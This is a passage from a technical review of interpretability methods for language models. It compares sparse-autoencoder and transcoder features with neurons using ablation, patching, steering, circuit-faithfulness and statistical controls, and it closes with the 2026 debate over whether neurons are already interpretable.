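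Marks and colleagues compared the estimates from attribution patching and integrated gradients with the effects of real edits to features in Pythia-70M, using 30 verb-agreement prompts. Attribution patching was generally accurate, but it underestimated effects in the first MLP layer and the early residual stream. Integrated gradients with ten points was much more accurate there. It takes more compute, partly because sites that feed into one another need separate calculations.

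Solinsky and Pakhomov found more serious omissions when they used gradients to search for MLP-output features that switch Pythia-70M from singular to plural verbs. They kept the 60 candidates with the largest gradients. In sentences like "The man in the park", the search found three features in the first MLP layer. In sentences where the noun was inside a relative clause, it found only one of them, although full-size edits showed that the other two also had strong effects. The search also missed important features of the token embeddings in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, so they tested every feature directly, 16,384 in Gemma and 32,768 in Llama. Gradients are therefore useful for making a shortlist, but the shortlist should be checked with real edits. Testing some features outside it gives an idea of how many the search missed.

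### The Arabic-script feature

Bricken and colleagues tested the Arabic-script feature in their one-layer model by subtracting f_i d_i from the MLP activations at every token of a text and recording how the log-probability of each actual next token changed. Ablation made the Arabic tokens less likely where the feature was strongly active and, to a lesser extent, where it was about half as active. The only tokens that became more likely were punctuation marks that Arabic shares with other scripts. These results come from individual example texts, so they show the direction of the effect better than its average size.

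For the opposite test, the researchers prompted the model with the numbers 1 to 10, separated by commas, which it would normally continue with more numbers. They then clamped the feature at its highest observed activation and sampled new text, and the model produced Arabic script. Together, the two edits show that the feature contributes to predictions of Arabic in real text and can make the model produce Arabic when nothing in the prompt calls for it.

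### Swapping names in a sentence

Cunningham and colleagues used patching to find the features behind a specific prediction. They tested Pythia-410M on the two-name task described earlier, with sentences such as "Then, Alice and Bob went to the store. Alice gave a snack to". They made a second version by replacing "Bob" with "Vanessa", then copied feature activations from the second sentence into the first. They measured the KL divergence between the patched model's predictions and its predictions for the second sentence. The main experiment used the residual stream at layer 11, not MLP activations.

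An automated search over 50 examples ordered the features so that each additional patch usually brought the predictions closer to the target. Reaching a given KL divergence from the target took fewer patches and a smaller total edit with SAE features than with principal components. A dictionary trained without a sparsity penalty did not have this advantage.

Dictionaries with a stronger sparsity penalty could not get as close to the target, however many features the researchers patched. The formula explains why. Patching all the features replaces the first sentence's reconstruction with the second's, but keeps the first sentence's error:

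x + Σ (f_i′ − f_i) d_i = x̂′ + e

Any information about the name that the SAE did not capture therefore stays unchanged, and sparser dictionaries generally leave more of that information in the reconstruction error.

Cunningham and colleagues ablated a feature that fires on apostrophes. This mainly lowered the logit for "s", the token that often follows an apostrophe.

### Feature circuits for verb agreement

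A *circuit* is a subset of a model's components that together produce a particular behaviour. Marks and colleagues looked for circuits made of SAE features in Pythia-70M, using SAEs with 32,768 features on every MLP output, attention output and residual stream layer. They ranked features with integrated gradients and kept those with an estimated effect above a threshold. They also treated the SAE's error at each site and token as a separate component, so that they could see how much of the behaviour the features didn't explain.

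To test a circuit C, they replaced everything outside it with average values and calculated

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

where M is the full model and ∅ means that every component has its average value. A score of 1 means that the circuit preserves the model's full preference for the correct verb. Fewer than 100 features and error terms preserved most of it, whereas it took about 1,500 neurons to preserve half. These scores leave out the first two layers, where components often respond to particular words that the test sentences may not contain.

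The comparison favours the SAE circuits because one error term is a whole vector and can hold far more information than a neuron. Removing the residual-stream error terms severely damaged performance, more than removing those from the MLP and attention outputs did. In the opposite test, ablating a few components of the circuit eliminated the model's ability to choose the right verb, even with all the error terms left in place. Doing the same with neurons took hundreds of ablations.

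Marks and colleagues inspected a smaller circuit of 86 components for sentence openings such as "The athlete that the managers like". Some features detected whether the subject was singular or plural, and others detected the start of the relative clause. Attention moved the singular or plural information to the end of the clause, where other features promoted the matching verb form. The circuit had a faithfulness of only 0.21, so it is at best a partial account of how the model chooses the verb.

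### Removing a gender cue from a classifier

Marks and colleagues also used ablation to correct a classifier that had learned the wrong rule. They trained it to distinguish professors from nurses using Pythia-70M's activations on short biographies. In the training data, every professor was male and every nurse was female, so gender predicted the answer perfectly. The test data had equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses.

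Using a method called SHIFT, the researchers first found a circuit of 67 features behind the classifier's decisions. They read examples for each feature and judged 55 of them irrelevant to profession. One of these fired on female-related words in women's biographies and promoted words such as "husband" and "née". The researchers then ablated all 55 features. They were able to choose them without any biographies that broke the correlation between gender and profession.

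| Classifier | Correct profession | Answer matches gender | Accuracy on worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| 55 neurons ablated | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| 55 features ablated (SHIFT) | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT, then retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

In the third column, 50% means that the answers no longer depend on gender. The worst group is the one with the lowest accuracy among the four combinations of gender and profession. The neurons did worse even though the researchers selected them using gender labels from the balanced data. They couldn't select neurons by reading examples, because almost none of the neurons were interpretable.

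Later work improved on the method. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) replaced the general-purpose SAEs with SAEs specialised for rare concepts, which raised accuracy on the worst group from 76.0% to 88.5% without retraining. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) selected features by fitting a sparse linear classifier to their activations. It achieved similar or slightly better accuracy in predicting profession, with fewer features and much less computing time.

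The task may be too easy to show that SAEs find abstract concepts. *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios* argues that features for specific tokens would be enough to solve it. Many features in the original circuit just detect gendered pronouns or names, which supports this objection. The experiment shows that people can identify and remove an obvious cue, but not that they could do the same with a cue that has no characteristic words.

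### Patching plural nouns

Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026) applied patching to the MLP outputs of Pythia-70M. Feature 134 in the first MLP layer is active on plural nouns. They took pairs of sentences such as "The dog that the woman sees" and "The dogs that the woman sees", and copied the feature's activation on the subject from one sentence to the other. They then measured how far this moved a later feature, or the verb score described above, towards its value in the other sentence:

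strength = (patched − original) / (other sentence − original)

One of the later features, in the last attention layer, helps select plural verbs. Giving "dogs" the singular value of feature 134 moved this later feature an average of 75% of the way to its singular level. Giving "dog" the plural value had a weaker effect. The researchers found few features for singular nouns and suggest that Pythia-70M marks plurals and treats the singular as the default.

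They repeated the test in larger models, using features of the token embeddings. For sentences with a relative clause, the main plural feature in Gemma 2 2B had a strength of 0.56 for switching to singular verbs and 0.26 for switching to plural ones. In Llama 3.1 8B, the strengths were 0.46 and 0.69. The models therefore all rely on plural features, but in Llama, removing the feature worked less well than adding it.

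### Ablating large sets of features

Broad properties of a text may depend on hundreds of features. In *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms*, Liu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) studied one such property, how strongly a text resembles a story. They selected residual-stream features and MLP neurons whose activity correlated with this property at 0.5 or higher across 13,530 texts. They then ablated each set on 394 other texts that people had rated.

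In GPT-2 small, one set contained 695 SAE features and the other contained 2,534 of the model's 36,864 MLP neurons. Ablating either set raised the loss more on texts that were more like stories, with a correlation of 0.83 for the features and 0.84 for the neurons. For random sets of the same size, the correlations were near zero.

The researchers also asked Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B to write stories and had two other language models rate the stories from 1 to 5. The table shows the change in the agency score, which measures how prominent the characters are and how actively they respond to events.

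| Ablated set | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Story-related SAE features | −1.86 | −1.53 |
| Random SAE features | −0.36 | −0.06 |
| Story-related MLP neurons | −0.67 | −0.43 |
| Random MLP neurons | −0.11 | −0.04 |

Liu and colleagues caution that the larger effect of the SAE features doesn't show that the residual stream matters more than the MLP neurons, since the selection method may favour some kinds of component.

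To look for side effects, they tested the edited models on other tasks. Compared with ablating random features, ablating the story features reduced accuracy at choosing the right ending for an English story by 9.1 percentage points in Gemma and 6.4 in Llama. Against the same baseline, accuracy on elementary science questions rose by 2.6 points in Gemma and fell by 0.3 in Llama. The damage was therefore fairly specific to stories, but the researchers had less success separating aspects of storytelling. Ablating the features most associated with agency lowered the score for the sequence of events more than ablating the features selected for events did.

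## What an intervention result shows

Clamping the Arabic-script feature made the one-layer model produce Arabic script, and ablating it made Arabic tokens less likely. These results support different claims, and neither alone shows that "Arabic script" is the right label.

| Claim | Test |
|---|---|
| The direction can change the output | Steer or clamp the feature |
| The model relies on the feature for this prediction | Ablate the feature, or patch in its value from a contrasting prompt |
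| The feature means what its label says | Check on new text that an edit changes the labelled property and leaves related ones alone |

The first claim is about *sufficiency*, since raising the feature is enough to produce the effect. The second is about *necessity*, since the prediction gets worse without the feature. A feature can be sufficient without being necessary if it is normally inactive on the prompts in question. It can also be necessary without being sufficient. For example, if an outcome equals the smaller of two feature activations, ablating either feature removes the outcome, but raising one alone does nothing.

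*RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) uses two scores to test a claim about what a feature means. Suppose a feature is thought to track a city's continent. Copying its value from a prompt about Tokyo into "Paris is in the continent of" should change the model's answer from Europe to Asia. The Cause score is the share of prompts whose answers change as predicted. The same edit in "People in Paris speak" should leave the answer as French, and the Isolation score is the share of such answers that stay the same.

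The final score is the average of the Cause and Isolation scores. An edit that turned Paris into Tokyo completely would score near 1 on Cause and near 0 on Isolation, while an edit that did nothing would score the reverse. Both would average about 0.5, so 0.5 is the baseline.

### When ablation has little effect

Ablating a feature can fail to change the output because another feature carries the same information. Suppose the output is min(f_1 + f_2, 2) and both features have an activation of 2. Ablating either one leaves the output at 2, but ablating both reduces it to 0. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) tests whether a component is a backup by measuring the effect of ablating it, first with the main component present and then with it removed. In this example, the effect of ablating the second feature changes from 0 to −2 once the first is removed. An irrelevant feature would have little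 effect in both cases.

*Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) describes a related problem called *feature sharding*, in which features with nearly the same decoder direction fire on different inputs. Ablating one feature has no effect on inputs where only the others fire, so its average effect over all examples of a concept understates how much the model uses the direction. Ablating all features with similar decoder directions together avoids this underestimate.

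Later layers can also compensate for an ablation, which researchers call *self-repair*. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found that after they ablated one attention layer, another made up for part of the loss. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, then measured this for single attention heads. A head's direct effect is what its output adds to the correct token's logit, leaving out anything later layers do with that output. They define

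self-repair = change in logit − change in direct effect

If ablating a head with a direct effect of 0.5 lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. For an SAE feature, the direct effect is its activation times its logit weight for the correct token.

Many late heads showed self-repair on ordinary text, but the amount varied greatly from token to token. Self-repair sometimes exceeded the head's original effect, so ablating a helpful head raised the correct token's logit. Therefore, no fixed correction factor can convert an ablation result into a feature's true importance.

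Rushing and Nanda attribute possibly 30% of self-repair to the final normalisation. Removing a component usually shortens the final residual vector, so the model divides by a smaller number and every remaining contribution grows. If S and S′ are the divisors before and after ablation, and no later layer responds,

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) · logit + (S/S′) · change in direct effect

If the logit is 15, the direct effect is 0.5 and S/S′ is 1.02, the two terms are 0.30 and −0.51, so the logit falls by only 0.21. This rescaling is the only form of self-repair possible in the one-layer model, because no other layer follows the MLP.

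Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that the compensation is already at work before the ablation. They studied judgements of true and false statements in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for over half of the preference for the right answer. The researchers varied these neurons gradually. If a neuron has activation a on one statement and a′ on a matching statement with the opposite answer, they set it to

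v = (a + a′)/2 − λ(a′ − a)/2

At λ = 1 the neuron keeps its normal value, at λ = 0 it no longer distinguishes the statements, and at λ = −1 it has the value from the other statement. Between −1 and 1, the contributions of most later neurons and other directions changed linearly with λ, and 68 of the 81 tested had a slope reliably different from zero. The slope was negative for 52 of them. Many of these worked against the right answer in the intact model, and did so less as the neuron's signal weakened. On this account, self-repair happens because existing opposition to the right answer weakens, not because backup components switch on. The researchers chose the 81 directions because they promote or suppress words for truth and falsity, so this kind of opposition may be less common elsewhere.

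On the same scale, zero can be an extreme value. If a feature has an activation of 6 on one prompt and 2 on its counterpart, setting it to 0 corresponds to λ = −2, well beyond the counterpart's value. If the feature is inactive on the counterpart, ablating it and patching it are the same edit.

### When an effect comes from abnormal activations

A large edit can disrupt the model simply because later layers rarely or never receive such inputs. Huang and colleagues recommend patching in values from real prompts, because most values a researcher could choose never occur in practice. This keeps the edited feature within its normal range, but its combination with the other features may still be unusual.

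Another control is an edit of the same size that is unrelated to the concept. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) uses this control in a vision model, with edits that match the real ablation in length and position but are unrelated to what the ablated block computed. If such an edit has the same effect as the real one, size alone could explain the result.

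For MLP activations in GPT-2 small, matching the length before the down-projection makes this test too easy, because most of a random edit falls in the null space of W_down. Rescaling each random direction r so that W_down r is as long as W_down d_i makes the test fairer. Using the directions of other active features makes it harder still, because real activations vary along them. Liu and Deng used this kind of control, pairing each semantic feature with a non-semantic feature of matched size that fired at the same position. The semantic feature had the larger effect in 88% to 100% of pairs, depending on the layer and model.

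### The subspace patching illusion

Patching can also create an effect through a route that the model doesn't normally use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show that this can happen when the patched direction is the sum of two parts. The activations differ between the prompts along the first part, but it lies in the null space of W_down. The second part can affect the output, but the activations are the same along it for both prompts. Patching along either part alone therefore doesn't change the output. Patching along their sum does, because the difference along the first part also shifts the activation along the second.

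Their smallest example is a network with hidden values h = (x, 0, x) and output y = 2h_2 + h_3, so that y = x. Only h_3 carries the signal to the output. Suppose we patch from the input 5 into the input 1 along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2. The hidden vectors differ by (4, 0, 4), and the component of this difference along that direction is (2, 2, 0). Adding it to (1, 0, 1) gives (3, 2, 1), so the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This is exactly the output for the input 5, even though h_1 never affects the output and h_2 is always zero without the patch.

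They found the same pattern in GPT-2 small on the task with two names. They trained a direction in the MLP activations of layer 8 so that patching it would make the model behave as if the names had swapped places. The table shows how much each patch reduced the difference between the right name's logit and the other name's.

| Patched | Reduction |
|---|---|
| Trained direction | 46.7% |
| Its part outside the null space | 13.5% |
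| Its part in the null space | 0% |
| All MLP activations in the layer | −8% |

Patching the whole layer slightly strengthened the preference, so the layer as a whole doesn't supply this information. The researchers found a direction with a stronger effect even after giving the MLP random weights. By contrast, a direction trained in the residual stream reduced the preference by 140.7%, close to the 123.6% from patching the entire vector.

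In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion". They argue that real activations also vary in null-space directions, so a correct description of what a layer represents will often include them. They point out that in the small network even the direction that carries the signal, (0, 0, 1), has a null-space part. Patching with only what remains after removing that part, (0, 0.4, 0.2), gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so the test seems to reject the correct direction.

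This counterexample depends on leaving the remainder at a length of 0.45. If the remainder is rescaled to length 1, it gives the full output of 5, but so does the rescaled remainder of the illusory direction. Because the network has only one output, all directions outside the null space lie on a single line, and the rescaled test can't distinguish them. A result in this small network therefore doesn't show whether the test works in GPT-2 small, where 768 dimensions remain.

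Wu and colleagues also note that the patch with the 46.7% effect changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they interpret as a failure to find relevant structure. Makelov and colleagues consider the shift in logits more informative, because one layer rarely decides an answer alone and three shifts of this size would together be enough to decide it. They acknowledge that the layer might instead contain two relevant signals that normally cancel, but find this less plausible. On either reading, the effect of the trained direction is poor evidence that the layer normally contributes to the answer.

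SAE training gives some protection, because a direction along which activations never vary doesn't help to reconstruct them. But an SAE has separate encoder rows and decoder directions, so a feature could still detect a difference in the null space and write it elsewhere. Removing the null-space part of d_i doesn't test for this, since that part never affects the MLP output. It is more useful to compare the patch with how the layer's output really differs between the two prompts. With w = W_down d_i, calculate

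r = (W_down(x′ − x) · w) / ((f_i′ − f_i) ‖w‖²)

A value near 1 means the layer's output normally changes along w by about as much as it does in the patch. A value near 0 means the patch adds a change the layer doesn't normally make, perhaps because other features cancel it. Patching the whole layer then shows whether its normal change affects the prediction.

### Features that detect a concept but don't produce it

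Steering with a feature often fails even when the feature detects its concept well. The encoder row determines when the feature fires, while the decoder direction determines what it adds to the activations. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) scores these two roles separately. The scoring starts from the 20 tokens with the highest logit weights for the feature. The *input score* is the share of the feature's most strongly activating tokens that are on this list.

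For the *output score*, they give the model the neutral prompt "In my experience," and strongly raise the feature, by ten times the largest feature activation they recorded. They then find the token on the list that ranks highest among the model's predictions. If it has probability p and rank r in a vocabulary of V tokens, the output score is the increase in

(1 − r/V) p

One feature in layer 8 of a Gemma 2 model fires on the word "primary", with an input score of 0.82 and an output score of 0.000005. Strong steering made the model repeat "school", apparently because the edit made the model process the previous word as "primary". A feature in layer 22 has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81 for words such as "hair". Steering it at a suitable strength produced a fluent sentence about a girl's hair, and a higher strength made the model repeat "hair".

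In Gemma 2 2B and 9B, features in the first half of the layers mostly had high input scores and output scores near zero. The pattern reversed in the last third, and few features scored high on both. These were residual-stream features, so the pattern may differ for MLP activations.

Selecting features by output score improved steering. With a threshold of 0.9, the average number of listed tokens in a generated text rose from 0.5–0.6 to 1.1–1.4, while removing the same number of features at random made no significant difference. This test favours the method because the output score measures how strongly a feature promotes those same tokens. AxBench, a more independent benchmark, also rates fluency and whether the text follows instructions. Requiring an output score of at least 0.1 raised the AxBench result from 0.293 to 0.546 at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, and from 0.387 to 0.470 at layer 31.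 The paper's headline gain of two to three times is relative to lower baseline scores from the original AxBench study.

A high output score supports only the claim that a direction can change the output, because the edit is far larger than normal activations. A feature's correlation with a behaviour is also a poor guide to steering. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) found that choosing the features with the highest statistical scores was not consistently the best strategy across tasks, and suggests adding split features that resemble a probe's direction.

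### Are single-token features necessary?

In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested the necessity of features that respond to one word and its variants. Such features are easy to match between SAEs because the word identifies the concept. The researchers selected features whose decoder directions matched one token's embedding much better than any other's. They then ablated each feature in the residual stream wherever it was active in 4,096 text sequences and measured the change in that token's logit.

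Each single-token feature was matched with a control, a feature of another kind from the same SAE whose average activation was within a factor of two of its own. A layer passed if ablating its single-token features lowered the logit significantly more than ablating the controls did, after correction for multiple testing. Of the 208 layers tested, 178 passed.

| Model | SAE family | Layers that passed | Recovery |
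|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | Gemma Scope | 26 of 26 | 71% |
| Gemma 2 2B | BatchTopK | 24 of 25 | 68% |
| Gemma 2 9B | Gemma Scope | 42 of 42 | 62% |
| Gemma 3 1B | Gemma Scope | 9 of 26 | 91% |
| Gemma 3 1B | BatchTopK | 18 of 25 | 68% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Llama Scope | 31 of 32 | 98% |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | Llama Scope | 28 of 32 | 96% |

Recovery is the share of features whose token stayed within twice its original rank, with an allowance for tokens near the top. The researchers ranked the tokens by applying the unembedding directly to the edited layer. High recovery suggests that other features carry much of the same information. Llama Scope features were the most redundant by this measure, but they came from different language models than the other two families, which could explain part of the gap. The other two families still differed considerably on the same model, Gemma 3 1B.

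The effect of an ablation also depended on its layer. In Gemma 2 2B, ablations in the last quarter of layers lowered the token's logit 13 to 30 times as much as those in the first quarter. Early ablations disrupted the layers after them more than late ablations did.

These results show an average difference between groups of features, but not that each feature is necessary. Among features for content nouns, for example, the average change in the logit was −0.063, and only 13% of the features changed it by more than 0.1. The measured token is the word the feature represents, which is usually not the correct next word, so a fall in its logit doesn't mean that the model predicts the text less well.

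Cho and colleagues recommend repeating ablations whenever the SAE changes. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) gives a criterion for comparing the results, which it applies to image inputs. If ablating a feature changes the output by δ, and ablating its match in a second SAE changes it by δ′, the error is

‖δ′ − δ‖² / ‖δ‖²

The match passes if the error is at most 0.25. An effect in the same direction but half as large only just passes.

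### A minimum set of controls

For a claim that one MLP feature affects a prediction, six controls cover the main alternatives:

1. Edit random directions that have the same length after the down-projection. If the feature's effect is larger than those of 99 random directions, the probability of this happening by chance is 1%.
2. Edit other features with similar density and average activation. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) used 20 such sets as controls for features involved in learning from examples in a prompt. Ablating the chosen features lowered accuracy in all 12 combinations of task and SAE type, by 4.3 to 82.1 percentage points.
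3. Find the best single neuron with the same search and the same prompts, then edit it by a comparable amount. A neuron picked by hand is too weak a competitor for the best of thousands of features.
4. Sweep the strength, as described earlier, and include the feature's value on the contrasting prompt.
5. Choose the feature, position and strength on one set of prompts, and report the effect on another. The new prompts should include both new words and new sentence patterns. Huang and colleagues test these separately, because a feature may generalise to new cities but not to new ways of asking about them.
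6. Correct for the number of features searched.

The last control matters because a dictionary offers so many chances to be lucky. Testing 24,576 features that have no effect at the usual 5% level would produce about 1,229 false positives. If each measurement had a standard error of 0.1, the largest apparent effect would typically be about 0.4. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which Cho and colleagues used, sorts the N p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last position k at which

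p_k ≤ 0.05 k/N

It accepts the first k results, of which at most about 5% should be false on average. With 24,576 features, a single strong result would need a p-value below about 0.000002, which requires a great many prompts or random directions. Choosing 20 candidates with one set of prompts and testing them on a fresh set is often easier. The threshold for each candidate is then 5% divided by 20, or 0.0025.

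## Whether the autoencoder improves on neurons and simpler methods

Every MLP layer already has neurons, which can be used without further training. An SAE takes a large training set, hours of GPU time and many design choices, so it is only worth training if it does something better than neurons. Other alternatives need no dictionary, such as a probe trained on labelled examples or a carefully written prompt. The best method depends on the task.

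### The 2023 case for learned features

The best-known evidence for learned features is the blind rating by Bricken and colleagues described earlier. The median interval of SAE feature activations scored 12 out of 14. The median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it. The rating covered the whole activation range, so a neuron that made sense only at its strongest activations could still score badly.

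These neurons came from a model with a single MLP layer of 512 neurons, which is few for representing a great deal of text. Llama 3.1 8B, by comparison, has 14,336 neurons in each of its 32 layers. The 2023 rating is therefore good evidence about the one-layer model, but we can infer little from it about neurons in current models.

### Circuits built from neurons

Like the blind rating, the verb-agreement results of Marks and colleagues favored features over neurons. Fewer than 100 features and error terms explained as much of the model's behavior as well over 1,000 neurons. Arora and colleagues ran the same benchmark on Llama 3.1 8B and found that most of the advantage depended on how researchers had set up the comparison.

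Earlier work often used the coordinates of the MLP output as its baseline. Switching to the MLP activations made the circuits about 100 times smaller, but they were still somewhat larger than SAE circuits when the components were chosen using integrated gradients. Estimating each component's effect with a different method, *RelP*, closed the remaining gap.

RelP changes how the backward pass handles nonlinear steps. SiLU, the nonlinearity in Llama's MLP layers, multiplies its input g by a factor between 0 and 1. At g = −1 the factor is about 0.27, so the output is −0.27. The ordinary gradient there is about 0.07, and multiplying it by the input gives an estimated contribution of −0.07, which is far too small. RelP treats the factor as a constant, so the gradient is 0.27 and the estimate is −0.27, matching the output. It also holds attention patterns and normalisation divisors constant. RelP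 halves the gradient where the gated MLP multiplies two numbers, because otherwise the whole product would be attributed to each number. The method needs one backward pass, compared with ten for integrated gradients in this experiment.

About 200 neurons chosen with RelP preserved nearly all of the model's preference for the right verb, and ablating them removed nearly all of it. Arora and colleagues measured both effects in the original model, so the altered backward pass affected only the choice of neurons. In a second task, where Llama had to name the capital of the state that contains a given city, they found small groups of neurons that represented the intermediate step from city to state. Steering these groups changed the answer.

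The SAEs in this comparison came from Llama Scope and decomposed the MLP output, the attention output and the residual stream. An SAE trained on the MLP activations might produce smaller circuits than any of these SAEs. A small circuit also isn't necessarily readable, because 200 neurons can determine a verb without each having a clear meaning.

### Transcoder features that copy neurons

Learned features and neurons may give similar circuits because many learned features are copies of neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for such copies in 13 public transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models. They call a feature a *neuron feature* if its encoder row and decoder direction closely match the input and output directions of the same neuron, usually with a cosine similarity above 0.6 or 0.7.

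In late layers of Gemma 3, neuron features made up 5.9% of the dictionary in the 1B model and 37.1% in the 27B model. But they fired more than ten times as often as other features on average, so they accounted for 57.9% and 82.8% of all feature activations. They were much less common in the first half of each model. A typical neuron feature in Gemma 3 4B fired only about a third as often as its neuron, so the transcoder copies the neuron's direction but responds in only some of the contexts where the neuron fires.

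Neuron features were also far more stable. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of TopK transcoders on layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, changing only the random seed. They then counted the features whose encoder and decoder both had a close match in the other run. The percentages below are calculated from their counts.

| Features in the transcoder | Neuron features that recurred | Other features that recurred |
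|---|---|---|
| 32,768 | 94% | 9% |
| 131,072 | 94% | 5% |
| 262,144 | 89% | 3% |
| 1,048,576 | 91% | 1% |

The widest transcoder learned a million features, of which about 22,000 were recurring. That is close to the number of neurons in the layer, which is 20,480 if each sign of a gated neuron counts separately.

The 1% figure partly reflects how these transcoders were trained. In the TopK transcoder with 262,144 features, the encoder rows of features that didn't match a neuron still had a median cosine similarity of 0.48 with their random starting values. Features that have barely moved will differ between runs with different seeds. In a JumpReLU transcoder, most live features did move, and a substantial number recurred without matching any neuron. Still, weighting features by how often they fire, which gives unused ones little influence, leaves a large gap at the same width, 81% against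 6%.

Shabalin and Piotrowski also compared the *Jacobians* of the transcoder and the MLP. A Jacobian is a matrix of how much each output coordinate changes for a small change in each input coordinate. In the same layer, the two Jacobians, flattened into vectors, had a cosine similarity of about 0.3. Neuron features alone matched that value, while the other features alone reached about 0.05. Even 0.3 is low, so the transcoder approximates the layer's output but responds differently to small input changes.

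They report similar patterns in SAEs trained on MLP outputs, although these SAEs learn fewer neuron features. For an SAE on MLP activations, the check is easy to run. Neuron j's direction is simply the j-th axis, so its cosine similarity with a decoder direction of length 1 is the direction's j-th entry. This code finds features whose encoder and decoder both match one neuron:

```python
enc = W_e / W_e.norm(dim=1, keepdim=True)
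dec_match, j = W_d.max(dim=1)
enc_match = enc.gather(1, j[:, None])[:, 0]
neuron_like = (dec_match >= 0.7) & (enc_match >= 0.7)
print(neuron_like.float().mean())
```

A random direction in GPT-2 small's 3,072 dimensions rarely has an entry above 0.1, so matches at 0.7 are not due to chance. In a gated model, the code also has to run with the signs of `W_e` and `W_d` reversed. Weighting the result by feature density is useful because a small share of the dictionary can account for most of the activity.

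### What the learned features add

Transcoders reconstruct the MLP output better than a small set of neurons does. When Shabalin and Piotrowski kept only the strongest neuron activations in Gemma 3 4B and set the rest to zero, the fraction of variance unexplained exceeded 1. Applying a learned linear map to the output of the remaining neurons gave a lower KL divergence in the model's predictions than the transcoders did, but the reconstruction was still much worse. They conclude that some of what transcoders learn improves reconstruction without affecting the model's predictions. The comparison favours the neurons, though, because the linear map's training included KL divergence. Karvonen's results on fine-tuning, described earlier, suggest that SAEs also improve when their training includes it.

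Learned features were clearly better than neurons at detecting specific two-word phrases. Shabalin and Piotrowski took 1,500 such phrases from web text and found the neuron and the transcoder feature that best identified each. In the text that activated each unit most strongly, the transcoder feature was responding to the right phrase 75.6% of the time, and the neuron almost never was. This was despite the neurons' nearly perfect mean AUC of 0.988, where AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen text with the phrase scores higher than one without it.

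These two results are compatible because the phrases are rare. Suppose a neuron fires on 1% of ordinary texts and on every text that contains a phrase found in one text in 100,000. Its AUC for detecting the phrase is about 0.995, so it does well in a balanced test. But only about one in 1,000 of the texts that activate it contains the phrase, so nobody looking at those texts would name the neuron after the phrase.

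The dictionary's other advantage over neurons is at weaker activations. One test measured how well a judge could tell the texts that activate one unit from those that activate other units. Neurons did about as well as transcoder features when the texts came from the strongest activations. When the texts came from the whole range of activations, the neurons' scores fell noticeably further than the transcoder features' scores. A dictionary is therefore more useful when the behaviour under study depends on moderate activations of many neurons.

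The transcoder can also separate meanings by combining neurons. When Gemma 3 4B had to translate the Russian word for "red", it activated three polysemantic neurons in layer 22 and no neuron specific to red. Transcoder features that combined two to four neurons responded specifically to red. Shabalin and Piotrowski call this preliminary evidence, and they are unsure how much the model itself uses such combinations as units.

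### Are networks "already clean"?

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire made a broader case for neurons, arguing that most apparent polysemanticity comes from a process he calls *recursive generalization*. In this process, a neuron starts by detecting one pattern and comes to detect related ones during training. For example, a neuron that detected "iy" came to detect "diy" and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain the original letters. Someone who saw only the first and last patterns would call the neuron polysemantic. He makes the same argument about the image neuron for cat faces and car fronts, which he thinks responds to V shapes.

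In his estimate for language models, Cammarata treats a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate "poles". In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of poles had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remained unexplained. He says the figures depend on how many weak activations an observer includes and on what counts as one job.

A 2023 project that Cammarata started at OpenAI judged only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable in GPT-2 XL, a larger relative of GPT-2 small. The newsletter thezvi points out that this isn't directly comparable with the 90% figure. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, Cammarata now finds one main meaning in about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons from GPT-2 XL. The neurons haven't changed, so the increase must come from better tools, a different standard, or both.

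Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks the standard is too loose. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* quotes him as calling the essay "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability" and reports that several of its examples still look polysemantic to him. According to Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, a 30 October revision to the essay clarifies that the image neuron still detects cats and cars and that the V shape is what they have in common. "V shape" may be a good enough description for predicting when the neuron fires, but you still can't tell from this neuron whether the image contains a cat.

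Nanda also worries that we could understand part of what a neuron does and still miss a different role it plays in combination with other neurons. SAE features have the same problem, since even good labels for individual features don't show how the model combines them.

In Goodfire's companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (November 2026) took more systematic measurements on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Setting the weakest 92.2% of its expert neuron activations to zero on each token raised the loss by only 2.9%. They then grouped each neuron's activations by the upstream components that caused them and the downstream components that used them. Most neurons had only one group, or one group that accounted for nearly all of the effect, but some were genuinely polysemantic.

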